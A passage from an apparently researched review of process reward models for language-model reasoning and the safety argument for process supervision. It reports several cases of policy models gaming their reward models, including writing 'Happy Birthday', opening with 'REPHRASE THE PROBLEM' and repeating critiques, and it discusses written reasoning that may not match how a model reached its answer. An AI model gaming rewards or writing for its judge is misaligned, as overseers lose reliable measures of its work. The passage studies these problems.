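The combination did best each time, but one small benchmark, AMC 2023, accounts for 4.5 points of its five-point lead over answer rewards in the middle row. The scores also come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't show what happened later in training.

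With step rewards alone, the policy model eventually learned to exploit the PRM. Around update 270, its rewards rose while its accuracy fell sharply. Instead of a solution, it wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM's score depends only on the text so far, so a harmless opening could score well even if no solution followed. The same weakness appears in the Mozart example, where the padded chain's lowest score is 0.90 and the useful chain's is 0.80. The minimum rule removes the benefit of padding, but it still rewards a model for avoiding risky statements.

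Other exploits depended on small details of the set-up. One choice of baseline penalised chains with many steps, so the model put its whole response into a single step. In a run with double the usual weight on step scores, the model began to write long, repetitive responses that still passed the answer check, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward a step for how much it raises the chance of success. They measure that chance with a second model, the prover, which continues the chain from before and after the step. If $p_t$ is the prover's success rate after step $t$, the reward signal is

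$$Q_t + \alpha\,(p_t - p_{t-1})$$

where $Q_t$ is the policy model's own chance of success after the step and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the progress term. The changes in $p_t$ add up to the difference between its final and initial values, so a chain can't earn more progress by being longer.

The policy model isn't useful as its own prover, because ordinary training on outcomes already compares each step with the model's expected success. Adding a reward for progress measured by its own chance of success leads to the same update. A very weak or very strong prover can't separate good steps from bad ones, because it fails or succeeds whichever step it continues from.

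One way to get a moderately strong prover is to sample $K$ answers from the policy model and count a success if any is right. If the policy model's success rate is $p$, the prover's is $1-(1-p)^K$. Suppose a step raises $p$ from 0.1 to 0.3. With four samples, the prover's rate rises from 0.34 to 0.76, a gain of 0.42. With 32 samples, it rises from 0.97 to almost 1, a gain of 0.03. In tests of beam search, Setlur and colleagues found that four samples worked best.

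One study used separate Gemma models as provers in reinforcement learning. Policy models with 2 and 9 billion parameters became more than 7% more accurate on mathematics than with outcome rewards alone, and the smaller one matched the accuracy of outcome-only training about six times faster. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both policy models, although both soon became stronger than it.

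When Setlur and colleagues used the prover's success rate as the reward, instead of the change in that rate, the policy model started every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A strong prover can still solve the question after that line, so the line earned a high reward without contributing anything. The policy model never learned a better strategy, and the same thing happened in several training runs.

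The table applies the three rules to the Mozart question, assuming that the prover starts with a success rate of 0.5 and always succeeds after the useful chain.

| Reward rule | Ten safe steps | Three useful steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 9.00 | 2.65 |
| Lowest score | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Total progress | 0 or less | 0.50 |

Only progress favours the useful chain here. But like continuation labelling, measuring progress requires a way to check final answers, and it rewards false steps that happen to lead to correct answers.

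### DeepSeek's reasons for dropping PRMs

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model mainly with rule-based rewards for right answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek-AI, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons:

- It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right. Labels from models may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
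- A learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, where the policy model raises its reward without doing the task better. Retraining the PRM costs computing power and complicates the training process.

DeepSeek-AI still considered PRMs good for ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but it judged their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning to be small compared with the extra computation. It gave no figures for this comparison, and added that its failures did not prove that the approach could not work.

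Later work has defined steps best for search agents, where each turn is a natural unit. There is still no standard way to divide a legal argument into steps.

Step judgement has improved a lot in mathematics. TIPS, which uses no step labels, finds errors there far better than a PRM trained on human step labels. But DeepSeek's objection was about general reasoning, where LSR-Ben showed that PRMs still do much worse.

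Reward hacking remains the most serious of the three problems. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of follow-up research, credits PRIME with reducing it by continually updating the PRM, but PRIME needs a way to check answers. Cheng and colleagues delayed reward hacking from update 25 to update 270, and reported it in every run that used only step rewards. Those experiments don't contradict DeepSeek-AI's claim that PRMs "inevitably" lead to reward hacking, though the claim may be too strong for every possible PRM.

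Reward hacking also affects rewards for whole answers. When DeepSeek-AI trained R1 on general requests, it limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because longer training with them risked reward hacking. It found rule-based checks and comparisons with a reference answer much more robust, but said that such comparisons do not extend well to long-form writing.

### Mixing step and answer rewards

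In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (July 2026), Palandye, Glick and Kaul compared different mixtures of step and answer rewards on GSM8K's grade-school problems. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with only half a billion parameters, for 580 updates per mixture. A program compared each intermediate calculation with the reference solution and rewarded the share that matched. It also penalised reasoning chains more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

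The accuracy figures in the table cover all 1,319 test questions. The other columns come from a sample of 45 questions and leave out two of the mixtures.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Logically valid chains | Deviation from reference length (steps) | Steps that match the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 | 79% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 | 64% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 | 84% |
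| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | – | – | – |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | – | – | – |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 | 77% |

Step rewards gave the highest accuracy, about ten points above answer rewards, but the chains got worse. Fewer than a quarter were logically valid, and the share of matching steps, which training rewarded, was lower than before training. Palandye and colleagues say in their abstract that step rewards produced more valid steps and lengths closer to the reference, but their results show the opposite for the model trained on steps only.

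A small answer reward seems to fix most of this. The mixture of 90% step reward and 10% answer reward lost 2.6 points of accuracy, but 27 of its 45 chains were valid, compared with 10 when only steps were rewarded. The 10/90 mixture scored lower than answer rewards alone, which is harder to explain. Palandye and colleagues suspect that the two rewards conflicted, but each mixture was trained only once, so the low score could also be due to chance.

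The result is weak evidence about learned PRMs. The program derived its step rewards from worked solutions, so there was no learned reward model to exploit, and each step reward carried more information than the final answer. Open-domain tasks rarely come with a worked solution that a program can compare line by line.

### Exploits outside mathematics

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained an agent on a more open-ended task, video editing, with a model judge scoring each turn. After update 30, the scores for individual turns kept rising while the reward for the finished video fell. The agent probably overused behaviour that the judge scored highly and ran out of turns. It failed to finish in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% when training rewarded only the finished video.

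Reducing the weight of the turn scores to zero between updates 20 and 30 restored performance. The agent then averaged 0.568 across three types of task, compared with 0.559 for outcome rewards alone, so the turn scores had added almost nothing to the final results.

Repetition is a common exploit. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to write critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training it kept repeating the same critique, which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that an agent rewarded for repeated attempts to fix a bug can simply rerun the same test to mislead the judge. Its remedy is a set of fixed checks that can only subtract points, so the agent gains nothing by gaming the checks.

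*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses a similar defence on a mathematics problem. A correct answer earns the full reward whatever the steps. A chain that goes in circles without reaching the answer loses 0.3 points, and one without a properly marked answer loses 0.5.

A PRM can also reward fluent writing that is wrong. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), policy models earned PRM rewards above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems, and changes in style accounted for 43% of the gain in reward. These were mathematics problems, where a PRM should find errors relatively easily. A confident but false sentence about case law may well be harder to catch.

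Reward models seem to differ in how they score cautious steps. The padded chain about Mozart exploits a PRM that gives high scores to safe statements. *HARVE* (2026) found the opposite bias in some models that score whole answers. One test compared good responses with copies that had hedges such as "this may depend on" removed. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scored the original higher only 21% of the time, and FsfairX, one of the models used to build OpenPRM, did so 40% of the time. Training with such a model as the reward could remove justified doubt from a medical answer. These results don't show whether OpenPRM inherited the bias.

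### The safety argument for process supervision

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Ought, 2022) made an influential case for rewarding reasoning instead of results. Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, credits the main ideas to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. Uesato also led the 2022 comparison of process and outcome feedback on GSM8K.

Measures of success are imperfect, so a capable AI system trained to score well on them might eventually find it easier to tamper with the measurements than to do the work. If people instead approve each step because it makes sense in advance, the argument goes, the system gains nothing from tampering with the result. Similarly, engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope because they understood the plan and its parts, even though they had no earlier launches of the same telescope to learn from.

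Process supervision might also help with tasks whose results arrive too late to train on, such as policy decisions and long-range forecasts. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* suggested that the method could be "both more performant and more aligned" if its mathematics results carried over to other fields, but said it was unknown whether they would.

Applied to PRMs, the argument needs three premises.

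#### Overseers can judge the steps

People can mostly judge whether reasoning steps are correct in mathematics, since experts agreed about most of the solutions considered for ProcessBench. Agreement is weaker outside mathematics, as the audit of PRO-Step's labels showed for steps that contained only reasoning. People may also be unable to judge the work of systems that know more than they do. Yang and colleagues note that evaluators may need help from models once tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty.

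Ought proposes dividing long tasks into short ones that people can understand, and giving overseers AI tools. A literature review, for example, becomes a series of questions about whether each study is relevant, randomised and free of serious bias. This works if every part makes sense on its own, but is less convincing for a legal memo whose main fault is an omission.

#### The written steps produce the answer

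An overseer who approves a model's written steps learns little about how the model works if it reaches its answer some other way. Palandye and colleagues cite earlier findings that written reasoning can be misleading. The model they trained on step rewards answered 64% of questions correctly, but only 22% of its sampled chains were valid. This is weak evidence that the model reached its answers in a way it didn't write down, since a chain can also be invalid because the model made a mistake and then recovered from it in writing.

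*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes models that reach right answers to science questions by guessing and then checking. It conjectures that rewards for final answers favour guessing over giving up. Penalising a bad method as well as a wrong answer might discourage guessing, but it might also teach a model to guess first and then write a plausible derivation.

Ought's answer is that developers could build the system from separate models that each do one small task and pass on a readable result, which would leave less room for hidden reasoning. A single language model that writes a long chain of thought leaves much more room for it, so the premise is weaker for most PRM training than for the systems Ought had in mind.

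#### Rewarding steps doesn't teach the model to write for the judge

When step scores become a training reward, policy models can learn to raise their scores without reasoning better. Some have learned to rephrase questions, repeat critiques or write "Happy Birthday" because those outputs scored well. More generally, training pressure on written reasoning can make it less informative about how a model reached its answer. To avoid interfering with R1's reasoning, DeepSeek-AI scored helpfulness on the final summary alone.

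A defender of process supervision can reply that writing for the judge is less dangerous than acting on the world to change a measurement. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* connects the idea to a later proposal, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). The overseer considers a step's long-term consequences, but training credits the step only with the overseer's approval, not with anything that happens later. This sets $\gamma$ to 0 in the return formula above. The model then has no incentive to prepare an exploit that raises its reward ten steps later, though it can still flatter the judge in the current step.

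The safety case depends on avoiding rewards for final answers, but the remedies that performed best in the experiments add them. Ought expected some compromise, and thought that mostly process-based systems with a little optimisation for outcomes would probably be safe enough. Cheng and colleagues' best recipe, which uses answers for a tenth of the problems, might fit that description, but the video-editing agent does not, because its training ended on outcomes alone.

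Commercial pressure also favors training on results. Ought concedes that training a whole system on its results can almost always improve any single metric. One commenter on the post doubts that developers would give up those gains to keep each part of a system understandable. Another replies that developers have their own reason to care about the process, because a system trained only on results may fail in unfamiliar situations.
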